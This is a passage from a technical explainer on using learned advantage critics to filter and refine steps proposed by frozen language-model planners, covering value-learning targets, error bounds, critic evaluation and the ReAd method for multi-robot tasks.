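The filter in the table's last row sets the probability of any step with zero or negative advantage to 0 and rescales the others, so "find a sponge" is still three times as likely as opening the cupboard, as it was under μ.

To apply the filter, the system draws proposals from μ until one passes, which takes 2.5 draws on average here. This doesn't require the planner's probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it therefore suits commercial models that don't reveal them. Their algorithm, ReAd, turns the filter into feedback for a frozen planner.

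When β is very small, exponential weighting shrinks the weights of negative-advantage steps to nothing, but it doesn't make the weights of the positive ones equal. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present the filter as this limit. In the limit, exponential weighting always opens the cupboard, while the filter does so a quarter of the time. Their proof that the filter improves on μ also averages over the states that μ visits, which in general is not enough to prove improvement. The conclusion still holds for a filter with exact advantages, because every accepted step has a positive advantage wherever it occurs, so the lemma applies directly.

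The filter's main weakness is that it treats an advantage of 0.09 the same as one of 0.39. In the example, it moves further from μ than exponential weighting with β = 0.2 (a KL divergence of 0.92, compared with 0.50), yet its expected Q is slightly lower. It also needs a fallback for states where no step passes. For instance, if all the steps are equally good, every advantage is zero and the filter rejects them all. A fresh, unscored draw from μ is a safe fallback because its advantage averages zero. Executing the last rejected proposal is unsafe because that step has just failed the test.

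*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compares the two rules on fixed datasets. The differences were small in most environments, including all the robot-manipulation tasks. The filter did better on simple tasks, but it could discard too much on complicated ones. On a humanoid running task, it used only 10% to 12% of the recorded actions, and a stricter version used 2% to 5%.

### What if the critic is wrong?

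So far the advantages have been the true ones. Now suppose that the system accepts a step only if its estimated advantage is at least ε, and that the critic overstates advantages by at most e. Every accepted step then has a true advantage of at least ε − e. The discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the lemma gives:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ (ε − e)/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.05, e = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is −0.15/0.1 = −1.5. In a task where the return lies between 0 and 1, no planner can lose more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The planner could get worse if, for example, the critic overstates the advantage of "pick up the sponge" by 0.2. The estimate would then be 0.09 instead of −0.11, and the worst of the three steps would pass.

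The bound for γ = 0.9 is based on about ten effective steps. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a version for fixed-length tasks that adds up the advantages without a discount. Under that version, a five-step plan could lose up to 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, which is again more than the 0.51 that μ could lose.

Raising the threshold to match the critic's error restores the guarantee, but the system then rejects some steps that are real improvements. With ε = 0.2, it would reject "find a sponge" even if the critic scored that step accurately. In states where no step is much better than μ's average, it would reject every step and fall back on μ. A safe threshold therefore tends to restrict the critic to the few decisions that matter most, which may be a sensible way to use a poor critic.

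Choosing the highest-scoring step has the same weakness. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result for a policy that always takes the best step according to an estimated value function. If the estimate is never wrong by more than d, the policy can lose up to 2γd/(1 − γ) compared with μ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.9.

These worst cases assume that the critic makes its largest mistake at every step. Bhandari and colleagues use averages to calculate the gain exactly. It equals the average benefit of perfect selection among the proposals minus the average loss from the selector's mistakes, all divided by 1 − γ. With four proposals in the sponge example, a perfect selector would raise expected Q from 0.51 to 0.68. A real selector could lose nearly 0.17 on average through its mistakes without making the planner worse, even if it sometimes chose the step of reaching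 for the missing sponge.

Averages are less reliable if the errors aren't random. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) warns that the filter's benefit depends on accurate advantages, so a biased critic undermines it. On its control tasks, replacing the fixed cut-off with a statistical test didn't improve final performance. As with Text2Motion's Q-functions, errors are also likely to be largest in unfamiliar situations, and here those are the situations where the new planner differs most from μ. If μ seldom opens the cupboard, its recordings contain little evidence about what to do once the cupboard is open. A small average error on those recordings is therefore weak evidence that the new planner is better, and running both planners on the same tasks is a much better test.

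### Why one critic supports one round of improvement

The critic's values apply when μ acts after the step being scored. Once the planner has changed, they still describe the old planner.

Repeating the exponential weighting with the old critic adds no new information. A second round with the same advantages gives μ × exp(2A/β), the same result as one round with half the β. Further rounds move toward the policy that always takes the step with the highest Q under μ. That policy is usually better than μ, but it can still be far from the best policy.

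Suppose the cupboard is locked and the key is on the counter. If μ seldom uses the key after picking it up, the critic correctly assigns a low Q to "pick up the key". The first round of improvement makes the planner more likely to unlock the cupboard when it is holding the key. Picking up the key is then worth much more, but only a critic trained on the improved planner's attempts will reflect that.

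The remedy is policy iteration, which estimates the current policy's values, uses them to improve the policy, and repeats. With exact values and a finite number of states and steps, it reaches the best possible policy. Advantage-weighted regression is an approximate version. In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues collected about 2,000 new samples in each round, kept the latest 50,000, and refitted both V and the policy. The old samples make μ a mixture of recent policies. Keeping more old samples made training steadier but could slow it down, because the policy had to stay close to a slowly changing mixture.

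Stopping after one round is reasonable if new attempts require a lot of resources. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) describes such one-step methods as simple and stable, but with limited final performance. Methods that take many steps usually need more computing, but they don't always change the policy more than a single step does. Under assumptions that include deterministic environments, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that one family of these methods gives the same policy as a single step when its penalty for departing from the data has a strength of 1.

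More rounds also don't help with steps that the planner never tries. Exponential weighting multiplies μ, so a step with zero probability stays at zero, and the new data contain nothing about it. Even steps with small probabilities can take too long to discover. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random would need about 10¹⁵ moves to reach the goal for the first time, and until then every estimated advantage would be zero. They avoid this by starting attempts from a wide range of states. In the kitchen, that would mean starting some attempts with the cupboard already open.

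## How is a value function for plan steps learned?

The guarantees in the last section assume known advantages. In practice, a developer has recordings of a planner's attempts, usually with a single success or failure at the end of each, and has to estimate the value of every step from them. The developer fits the critic by ordinary regression, training it to take a state and a step and output a number close to a target. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that target.

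Suppose the robot looks for a sponge, opens the sink cupboard, picks up the sponge and starts to wipe the floor, but the sponge slips out of its gripper and the attempt fails. The table gives three possible targets for each step, using γ = 1 and made-up estimates for a half-trained critic.

| Step | Observed return | Estimate for the next state | Mixture of the two (λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "find a sponge" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
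| "open the sink cupboard" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "pick up the sponge" | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "wipe the floor" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Observed returns

Monte Carlo regression uses the first column of numbers. It minimises the squared difference between the critic's output and the return G that followed the step:

loss = ( Q(s,a) − G )²

Training with squared error moves the critic's output towards the average return, so with enough attempts the critic approaches the true Q of the planner that made the recordings. The critic's own errors never affect the targets. The drawback is that individual returns are noisy. A step with a Q of 0.6 produces a return of 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging 16 attempts from the same point reduces this to 0.12, which is still large when the Q values of "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge" differ by only 0.2.

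Collecting 16 attempts from the same point is also awkward, because the state is the whole history and long histories rarely repeat. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) runs the planner many times on each task, pools the attempts that share a history and a next step, and uses their average return as the target. Choudhury also tried training the critic only to rank pairs of steps from the same state, which worked about equally well. Ranking seems closer to what a planner needs, but it may not have done better because few states had more than one recorded step, and ranking discards the states with only one.

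### Bootstrapping from the next state

Temporal-difference learning replaces the rest of the attempt with the critic's own estimate:

target = r + γV(s′)

In the example, the slip lowers the target only for the step where it happened, and the target for opening the cupboard stays at 0.90. This target is less noisy because it depends on the result of one step rather than on everything that followed. But it is biased whenever the critic is wrong. If the critic gave the open cupboard 0.3, the target for opening it would be 0.3 however often the robot went on to succeed, until training corrected the later estimate. The effect of a success or failure also moves back only one step at a time.

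The last column mixes the two. The parameter λ sets how far later surprises count towards earlier steps, from λ = 0 (the next estimate only) to λ = 1 (the observed return). Xi and colleagues train their AgentPRM model this way, with λ = 0.95, using a standard formula called generalised advantage estimation:

Q̂ₜ = Qₜ₋₁ + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γQₜ − Qₜ₋₁

Qₜ is the model's present score for step t, and Q̂ₜ is the new target. The final step's target is simply the outcome.

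The formula uses the score of the previous step as the value of the present state. That is correct only if every step has a fixed result. If the robot finds a sponge half the time it looks for one, the change in Q from one step to the next reflects luck as well as the robot's choice. The model's extra training term for progress relies on the same substitution.

The mixture worked well in simulated environments. Xi and colleagues compared AgentPRM with a model trained to predict, at every step, the attempt's final result. They used each to guide a search with a 3-billion-parameter planner. The search kept eight partial attempts and tried eight next steps for each. AgentPRM reached 76.0% on WebShop and 56.7% on TextCraft, a crafting game, compared with 54.5% and 44.3% for the other model. On BabyAI, a grid world, the two scored about the same. AgentPRM differs from the other model in both its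 target and its added progress term, so this comparison can't separate their effects, though removing the progress term alone also hurt results.

### Implicit Q-learning

Both targets so far estimate how well the recorded planner does, including its recurring mistakes. Ordinary Q-learning instead estimates how well a planner would do if it always chose the best step. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum runs over every possible next step. For a language model, the possible steps include every sentence it could write. The recordings cover hardly any of them, so the maximum tends to fall on an untried step whose value the critic overestimates.

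Implicit Q-learning, a method from 2021, gets a similar effect from recorded steps alone. It trains two functions. V learns from Q by minimising an expectile loss:

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally, and V settles at the average Q of the recorded steps. A higher τ penalises V more for being too low than for being too high, which pushes V towards the Q of the best recorded step. Q is then trained on the target r + γV(s′), which averages over whatever happened next.

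For the three kitchen steps, weighted by how often μ takes them, V is 0.51 at τ = 0.5, 0.57 at 0.7, 0.60 at 0.8 and 0.68 at 0.9. V approaches 0.9, the Q of opening the cupboard, only as τ approaches 1. The method never uses the value of a step that is missing from the data.

A high τ also gives extra weight to any recorded step that the critic overrates. *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) trained critics this way to choose among actions proposed for web agents. It set τ to 0.8 for recordings from GPT-4.1, 82% of which were successful. For two weaker planners, with success rates of 72% and 48%, it lowered τ to 0.7 because higher settings made the critic overconfident and worsened the results.

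### Labels from repeated attempts and search trees

One way to get data for a target is to return to a step and continue from it many times. Xi and colleagues compared this approach, with 16 continuations per step, against their own method. Following earlier work, they labelled a step 1 if any of the 16 succeeded and 0 otherwise.

This label is much cruder than an average. A step with a Q of 0.1 would get a 1 about 81% of the time. All three kitchen steps would almost always get a 1, so the critic couldn't learn to prefer the cupboard to the missing sponge. Xi and colleagues found that their method did better with less data. On WebShop, the repeated attempts used 1.9 times as many tokens, but the same search reached 70.5%, compared with 76.0% using their method. On BabyAI, the repeated attempts used 2.8 times as many tokens and scored 88.3, compared with 89.8. Averaging the 16 results would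 have been a fairer test of Monte Carlo labels.

A search tree spends its attempts more selectively. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, first train a planner to imitate expert attempts, then let it branch off at early steps to try alternatives. Each branch runs to the end of the task. If it earns some reward, the search later branches from its steps too, but if it earns nothing, the search abandons it. The labels then pass from the end of each branch back to the start:

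Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum covers only the next steps in the tree and γ is 0.9. Finally, QLASS rescales the labels so that the lowest in each tree is 0 and the highest is 1.

The rule labels a step by the best outcome that ever followed it. If "pick up the sponge" usually fails but the robot once recovered and finished two steps later, the step's label before rescaling is 0.81. This is reasonable unless the recovery was luck that the planner can't repeat. A label can also be too low. A step with a Q of 0.6 has a 40% chance of failing on its first continuation, and if the search then abandons that branch, the label stays at 0.

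QLASS nevertheless did well on text-based tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter planner, it scored 82.8 out of 100 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 67.2 for the imitation-trained planner alone and 69.4 for the best of six attempts. On WebShop, the corresponding scores were 70.3, 63.1 and 67.9. The published procedure also chooses among finished attempts by their true final reward, so the critic may not account for the whole gain, although the best-of-six baseline chose the same way. A cleaner comparison used the same trees with different labels to select training data for the planner. The best-child labels worked best, and averaging the final rewards was slightly better than copying one final reward to every step.

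### Labels from formal planning problems

For some problems, a program can work out the right answer without any attempts. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use puzzles and delivery tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which states exactly when each action is possible and what it changes. In each state, they sample several random actions and use a planning program that guarantees a shortest plan to label them:

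| What the action does | Label |
|---|---|
| Is impossible in this state | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the best remaining plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Is possible but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Begins a shortest plan | 1 |

The program then takes the best action and repeats the process from the new state. Templates turn each action into a sentence. Pisano and Navigli used this method to produce nearly a million labelled steps in 11 kinds of problem without running a language model.

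The labels are precise, but they aren't action values. An impossible command often leaves the environment unchanged and wastes only one turn, while an action that makes the goal unreachable ruins the attempt. The second is clearly worse in terms of Q, yet it gets the higher label. Detours of one move and ten moves can also get the same label, 0.75. And since the program always continues along a shortest plan, the critic is trained on many possible mistakes but never on a step taken after one.

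Pisano and Navigli tested their critics on finding the first error in written reasoning, not on guiding an agent. Adding the planning data produced an average relative gain of 13.4% on a mathematical benchmark, most of it from one weak model that rose from 30.4 to 44.0. The strongest model went from 73.5 to 73.6. The effect on planning was much larger. On a kind of problem held out of training, the strongest model's score rose from 17.3 to 90.3, though the test sentences came from the same sort of templates as the training data.

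### Reading advantages off a trained model

The policy formula from the last section turns advantages into a new policy by multiplying μ's probabilities by exp(A/β). Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, run it backwards. Many language models have already gone through reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Under that objective, the best policy over a whole task is:

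π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

Q* is the expected return after the step, less future penalties, if π* acts from then on. Substituting this policy back into the objective gives V*(s) = β log Z(s) for the value of the state. Taking logarithms of the formula then gives:

β log[ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is an advantage, and the left-hand side can be computed from the two models' probabilities alone. Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage. Computing it requires no labels or critic, and the equation still holds when the environment responds at random.

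In the kitchen example, reweighting with β = 0.2 changed the probabilities of the three steps from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. Multiplying the log ratios by β gives advantages of −0.19, 0.01 and 0.31, compared with the original −0.11, 0.09 and 0.39. The differences between steps are the same, but every advantage is 0.08 lower because the value of the state is now 0.59, the new policy's expected Q of 0.69 minus a penalty of 0.10. A threshold of zero therefore no longer separates steps that are better than μ's average from those that are worse.

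The proof assumes that training found the best possible policy and that the user has the actual reference model. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is hard to check for public models. Some training methods have no explicit penalty and only clip large changes in probability. For these methods, Oh and colleagues prove that the policy stays near the reference, but this alone doesn't make the log ratio an advantage.

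Using the wrong reference can make the score much less effective. Oh and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so that they knew the true reference. When the score used that reference to choose among 128 attempts, it found a successful one for every test puzzle. When it used the publicly released base model instead, it did only 4.1 points better than a random choice. On FrozenLake, where moves sometimes go wrong by chance, the two references gave similar, modest gains.

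On existing models, the score predicted success fairly well. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 for four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments of the same attempts had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.73. On the retail tasks, Claude's judgments were better predictors for three of the four models. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and for one model the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.96.

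For each setting, these figures also use the best of 25 ways to combine token scores. In theory, summing the log ratios over a step's tokens gives its advantage, but averages, minimums and maximums often worked better. With one fixed rule for every setting, the score ranked second of eight methods at predicting success, behind Claude.

### Whose future does the score describe?

Each kind of label assumes a different policy after the step.

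| Source of the score | What happens after the step |
|---|---|
| Average returns, or temporal differences on the planner's own attempts | The recorded planner carries on |
| One success among 16 continuations | The recorded planner gets 16 tries |
| QLASS | The best continuation in the tree follows |
| Implicit Q-learning | A planner carries on that favours the better recorded steps |
| Formal planning labels | An optimal planner carries on |
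| Progress advantage | The model carries on as trained by reinforcement learning |

In the locked-cupboard example, a label that assumes an optimal planner is high for "pick up the key". If μ never uses the key, a robot that follows the label for that one step and then follows μ will have the key but leave the cupboard locked. The performance difference lemma applies only to the first kind of score in the table.

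Choudhury used policy iteration to train a 3-billion-parameter planner on ALFWorld. Over three rounds, the share of unseen tasks it solved rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. The biggest gain came in the second round, probably because that round's critic had more successful attempts to learn from.

### What does the critic read?

The critic that takes the least compute to train is a small network that takes a frozen model's output as input. Biré and colleagues feed the screenshot, the task and the proposed action through a vision-language model, which turns each into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. They train only the small network, which converts the embeddings into a Q value. This makes retraining quick, but the network can't recover details the embeddings omit, such as whether a button is greyed out.

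QLASS attaches its small network, called a value head, to a language model that has already learned to act in the environment. The head has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the language model can stay frozen or be trained with it. Lin and colleagues argue that starting from a language model gives the critic general knowledge that it couldn't learn from a few thousand attempts. Choudhury fine-tunes a whole 3-billion-parameter model, the same size as the planner, to serve as the critic.

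A larger critic can detect subtler differences between steps, but it can also memorise noisy labels more easily, and each score takes more compute because it requires a full pass through the model. A critic's inputs can matter as much as its size. Some critics also receive a separate goal, or facts unavailable to the planner, such as an object's true location.

### Steps that the data leave out

None of these methods can measure the value of a step that is missing from the recordings. In 200 attempts, μ would open the cupboard first about 20 times, which is enough for a rough estimate, but a weaker planner might never do it. The recordings might also never show the robot pulling a sponge out from under a stack of glasses. The critic would still score that step based on similar-looking ones, such as picking a sponge up from the counter, and the score would probably be high.

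Bad steps are especially hard to cover in training data. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't repeatedly delete a file or send an email to see what happens. QLASS does little further exploration of failing branches. Pisano and Navigli could safely label steps that make a puzzle unsolvable, but few of their puzzles contain any, because most can still be solved from almost every state.

Having the planner try steps it wouldn't normally choose can widen the range of training data. Biré and colleagues had web agents sometimes pick at random from several proposals, trained a critic on the results, and then used that critic to collect better attempts. Random choices lower the success rate during data collection. On their benchmark, an agent that always chose randomly among GPT-4.1's proposals solved 72.1% of tasks, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4.1 acting normally.

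More attempts also reduce noise. In one of Choudhury's experiments, a planner was trained against a critic built from 10,000 attempts, and its success rate fell from about 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed the critic's targets equally with advantages estimated from 70,000 attempts by an existing, moderately good planner. Training became stable, and the success rate reached 82%.

Expert demonstrations can supply the good steps that a weak planner misses. Choudhury uses them to train a critic without any reward signal, starting from the fact that a step's reward equals the drop in value that it leaves to be explained:

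r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), averaged over what follows

Training makes the right-hand side large for the expert's steps and small for the planner's. With 10,000 demonstrations, the planner reached 82.8% after one round, compared with 73.9% after one round of learning from outcomes. The expert had been trained earlier with help from GPT-4o, so the method relies on whoever supplies the demonstrations to find good steps.

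### How can a developer test a critic?

Researchers commonly test the critic in three ways. Ranking accuracy measures how often the critic puts the better of two options first. Calibration measures whether steps scored 0.7 lead to success about 70% of the time. Downstream success measures whether a planner completes more tasks with the critic than without it.

A critic can be well calibrated without ranking steps correctly, and vice versa. A critic that scored every kitchen step 0.51 would be perfectly calibrated on average over μ's choices but useless for choosing among them. One that scored the steps 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09 would always find the best one but badly understate the chance of success. QLASS's rescaling causes a similar problem, because the best steps in a nearly hopeless task and an easy one can both get a label of 1.

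Ranking accuracy also depends on whether the test compares attempts at the same task or at different tasks. One of Oh and colleagues' baselines scores an attempt by how confident the model was in its own words. For the small Gemma model on the airline tasks, this score had an AUROC of 0.84 at predicting success. But using it to choose among eight attempts at the same task led to success 34.0% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a random choice. The score apparently distinguished easy tasks from hard ones, as in Hathidara's experiments, but not better attempts from worse ones at the same task. The progress advantage had a similar AUROC of 0.865, but choosing by it raised success to 48%.

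Users care most about downstream success, but it measures the planner, the search and the critic together. It is also noisy. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 75%, the standard error is about four points, so many published differences are too small to be good evidence that one critic is better than another. For instance, Oh and colleagues report that their score beat a version of AgentPRM on WebShop by 35% to 33%.

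A high score from the critic is no substitute for measuring actual success. In one of Choudhury's training runs, the critic's average score on validation tasks kept rising while the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Scores from several critics trained on different parts of the data all rose together, so comparing them did not reveal the drop.

The most direct way to test how well a critic chooses steps is to return to states it hasn't seen, run each candidate step many times, and compare the results with the critic's ranking. Separating a Q of 0.6 from one of 0.4 by two standard errors takes about 48 runs of each step, while separating 0.9 from 0.6 takes about 15. The runs must also use the planner that will act after the step.

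## How does an advantage score make a frozen language model re-plan?

A developer with a critic may be unable to train the planner, for example because a company sells access to the model but not its weights. The system can still give the planner the critic's scores and wait to act until the planner proposes a step that scores high enough. Reinforced Advantage feedback (ReAd), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does both. The planner's weights stay frozen, so any improvement has to come from its input and from which of its proposals the robots carry out.

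### The refinement loop

ReAd's pseudocode repeats the following procedure at every time step, where ε is the threshold:

1. The system gives the planner the current state and the history of earlier states, steps and advantages, and asks for the step with the highest advantage. It also doubles ε.
2. The planner proposes a step, and the critic estimates its advantage.
3. The system halves ε.
4. If the advantage is above ε, the robots carry out the step. If not, the system adds the rejected step and its score to the prompt and goes back to the second operation.

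In the spilled-drink example, suppose the first proposal's advantage must exceed a threshold of 0.1. The planner proposes "pick up the sponge", which has an advantage of −0.11, so the robot doesn't move. The system returns the step to the planner with its score and asks for a better one. The planner then proposes "find a sponge", which has an advantage of 0.09. That is below the first threshold, but the threshold is now 0.05, so the robot starts looking for a sponge.

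If the planner had started with "find a sponge", the system would have rejected it, and the next proposal might have been to open the sink cupboard, which has an advantage of 0.39. A better first proposal can therefore be rejected and lead to a better plan, whereas with a worse one, the strict threshold is applied to a step that would have failed anyway. The loop stops at the first acceptable step and cannot check whether the planner had a much better one.

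The score also includes no reason for the rejection. The planner can infer from a score of −0.11 that reaching for the sponge is a poor idea, but not that the sponge is missing. It has to guess the reason from the state description and what it learned about kitchens in training. ReAd relies on the language model to guess well, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe the planner as an optimiser.

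Halving the threshold helps in states where no step is much better than the planner's average. But repeated halving never brings a positive threshold to zero, so a state where all the steps are equally good still needs a fallback, as it did with the simple filter. The pseudocode also doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a working system must add a limit. The limit can probably be low. Hong and colleagues, whose planner also revises its proposals using a critic's estimates, found that one extra round was enough for good performance on their tasks. Further attempts also give a noisy critic more chances to overrate a bad step.

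If a programmer follows the doubling and halving rules literally, the one doubling per time step cancels only one halving. If the robots act on the third proposal, after thresholds of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the next time step begins with a threshold of 0.025. One hard decision early on therefore lowers the threshold for the rest of the task, which is probably not intended.

Halving a negative threshold would also make the test stricter after each rejection instead of more lenient. One of the real exchanges that Zhang and colleagues reproduce has a threshold of −0.2, and halving it gives −0.1, which is harder to pass. Resetting the threshold at every time step and subtracting a fixed amount after each rejection would avoid both problems.

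### Using WAIT to estimate the value of a state

Calculating an advantage requires both Q(s,a) and V(s). Zhang and colleagues get V(s) from their existing critic by using its Q-value for doing nothing. This avoids training a second network or averaging Q over many steps drawn from the planner, which would take many queries.

They give every robot a WAIT action. If all the robots wait, and waiting changes nothing and earns nothing, the next state is the same as the present one. The general equation for Q then becomes:

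Q(s,WAIT) = 0 + γV(s)

Dividing by γ gives the value of the state, and the team's advantage follows:

V(s) = Q(s,WAIT)/γ

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,WAIT)/γ

For example, if γ is 0.9 and V(s) is 0.5, waiting has a Q of 0.45, because it delays everything by one time step. A plan with a Q of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.45/0.9 = 0.1. This is ReAd's joint score, which covers the actions of all the robots at once. (The pseudocode for this score has 1/2 where it should have 1/γ. Anyone who copies it will get a critic that approves almost everything. With the numbers above, a plan with a Q of 0.3 would score 0.075 instead of −0.2.)

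The identity removes the need for a separate network, but it makes every score in a state depend on the critic's estimate of Q(s,WAIT). An error in that estimate shifts the advantages of all the proposals by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but can change which ones pass the threshold. In the sponge example, where γ is 1, Q(s,WAIT) should be 0.51. If the critic put it at 0.35, every advantage would rise by 0.16, and "pick up the sponge" would pass a threshold of zero with a score of 0.05. Such errors seem likely because a sensible planner rarely has the whole team stand still, so its recordings contain few examples of what happens next.

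The identity is also false when the world changes while the robots wait. Overcooked-AI is a simulated game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup, and the soup keeps cooking whatever they do. Suppose the soup needs three more time steps, serving it then earns a reward of 1, and the cooks have nothing else to do. With γ = 0.9, the value of the state is 0.9³ = 0.729. Waiting is optimal, so its Q-value is also 0.729 and its true advantage is zero. But the formula gives a state value of 0.729/0.9 = 0.81, and therefore an advantage of −0.081 for waiting.

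The joint score for having everyone wait can never be positive when returns are positive, because the formula subtracts Q(s,WAIT)/γ from Q(s,WAIT). A system with a threshold of zero or more would therefore keep prompting the cooks to choose another action. This is harmless if someone still needs to fetch a plate, but it could make the cooks abandon a soup that is nearly ready.

How much this matters depends mostly on γ. If waiting earns no reward, the formula overstates V(s) by V(s′) − V(s), the amount by which waiting improves the situation. With γ = 0.99, the error in the soup example is less than 0.01. With a time limit, the formula understates V(s) instead. If the team has 15 time steps to finish, waiting uses one up and leaves the team worse off, even though nothing in the room has moved.

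### Dividing an advantage among several robots

When several robots share a plan, a low joint score shows that the plan is poor but not which robot's action to change. ReAd splits the joint score into a sequential score for each robot. The robots choose actions in a fixed order, and each robot's score is the change in expected return that its action makes, given the actions chosen before it.

Let Q₁ be the expected return if the first robot takes its chosen action and the others choose as μ would. Let Q₂ be the expected return if the first two robots take their chosen actions, and so on. With n robots, Qₙ is the ordinary Q(s,a) for the whole plan. With none of the actions fixed, the expected return is V(s), which we can call Q₀. The joint advantage is then:

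A(s,a) = Qₙ − Q₀ = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁)

The middle terms cancel, as they did in the proof of the performance difference lemma, so the robots' scores add up to the team's score. If each robot's score is positive, the team's score is too.

The developer can learn the intermediate values from the existing recordings by training a critic on the same returns and giving it the actions of only the first few robots. Regression then averages over the other robots' actions in the data, which matches the definition of each Qᵢ.

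In an example with invented numbers, one robot holds a dustpan, another holds a broom, and V(s) is 0.5. The dustpan robot chooses first.

| Plan | Dustpan robot's score | Broom robot's score | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the green cube | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Dustpan goes to the green cube, broom to the yellow one | 0.08 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Both go to the far cube | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

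In the second plan, the joint score of −0.10 could lead the planner to change either robot's action. The sequential scores show that the dustpan robot can keep its action and only the broom robot needs a new one. Choosing one robot's action at a time also makes the search smaller. If each robot has ten possible actions, the planner considers at most 20 options instead of 100 joint plans.

The sequential version rejects the third plan at the first robot, even though it is the best of the three. Going to the far cube with a dustpan is a bad idea if the broom robot behaves as usual, and the first score can't account for the planner being about to send the broom there too. The joint version would accept this plan if the planner proposed it. Positive scores for every robot guarantee a positive total, but the total can be positive even when some of the scores are not. The sequential version therefore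 puts steps at a disadvantage if they help only when a teammate also does something unusual, and these are arguably the steps for which a team most needs a plan.

The scores also depend on which robot chooses first. If the broom robot chose first, it would get the low score for heading to the far cube, and the dustpan robot would get the credit for joining it. The scores are correct for deciding what to do next, but they don't fairly measure how much each robot contributed.

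The same decomposition is useful in training. *SAT* (2026) updates several language models one after another, and each model's advantage accounts for the models already updated.

### Results on sweeping, sandwiches and soup

Zhang and colleagues tested ReAd with GPT-4-Turbo, which has long since fallen behind the best models, and ran each method ten times per task. Their main benchmark, DV-RoCoBench, consists of harder versions of three simulated tasks for teams of robots, which they describe on their project page. In the first, two robots sweep up cubes and dump them in a bin. In the second, two robots stack a sandwich in the exact order of a recipe. In the third, three robots move cubes to target positions.

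RoCo, the method closest to ReAd in performance, gives each robot its own language model and produces a plan through dialogue between the models. Reflexion prompts a planner to write an analysis of what went wrong. On the hardest sweeping task, with three yellow and three green cubes to collect, ReAd succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, RoCo in 6 and Reflexion in 3.

Ten runs of each method are too few to tell whether ReAd is better than RoCo. If the two were equally good and succeeded in 14 of their 20 combined runs, their success counts would differ by at least two about 63% of the time. The gap between ReAd and Reflexion is stronger evidence of a real difference, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A study would need roughly 80 runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 80% and 60%.

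When Zhang and colleagues removed the refinement loop, success fell from 0.8 to 0.6. This experiment is the most relevant to whether rejecting steps helps, because the planner and the critic's training data stayed the same, but the result again rests on a difference of two runs.

The most convincing result came from a test in which Zhang and colleagues reset the environment at the third time step of a sandwich task but left the conversation history unchanged. The history still described the robots as having stacked ingredients that were now back on the table. ReAd recovered in all ten runs and RoCo in none. When RoCo's models were told about the reset, they succeeded in five of ten. A gap as large as ten against five would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

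ReAd probably did well here because its critic scores each proposal against the current state. Adding the fourth ingredient to a sandwich that no longer exists has a low value, so the system rejects that step until the planner starts again. The test also puts RoCo at a disadvantage, because it leaves a false record in the prompt. Clearing the history after the reset would have been a useful comparison, since it is simple and requires no critic. Still, robots do drop things, and a planner that relies on its record of past actions is likely to fail in the same way.

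ReAd also beat the other methods in Overcooked-AI, where Zhang and colleagues used the joint score. One layout, Forced Coordination, separates the cooks, so they have to pass ingredients and plates across a counter. The soup cooks by itself, so the WAIT identity is false in some states, but the resulting errors were evidently small enough for the scores to be useful.

### How many queries does it save?

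In the experiments, ReAd needed fewer queries to the planner and fewer time steps than the baselines, even though each rejection requires another query. A bad step that the robots carry out can take several time steps to undo, and each of those requires at least one query.

RoCo, one of the baselines, queries a language model each time a robot contributes to the dialogue. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of dialogue with two other approaches in a household simulator and found that it took the longest and used far too many tokens. Part of the saving relative to RoCo therefore comes from not having the robots talk.

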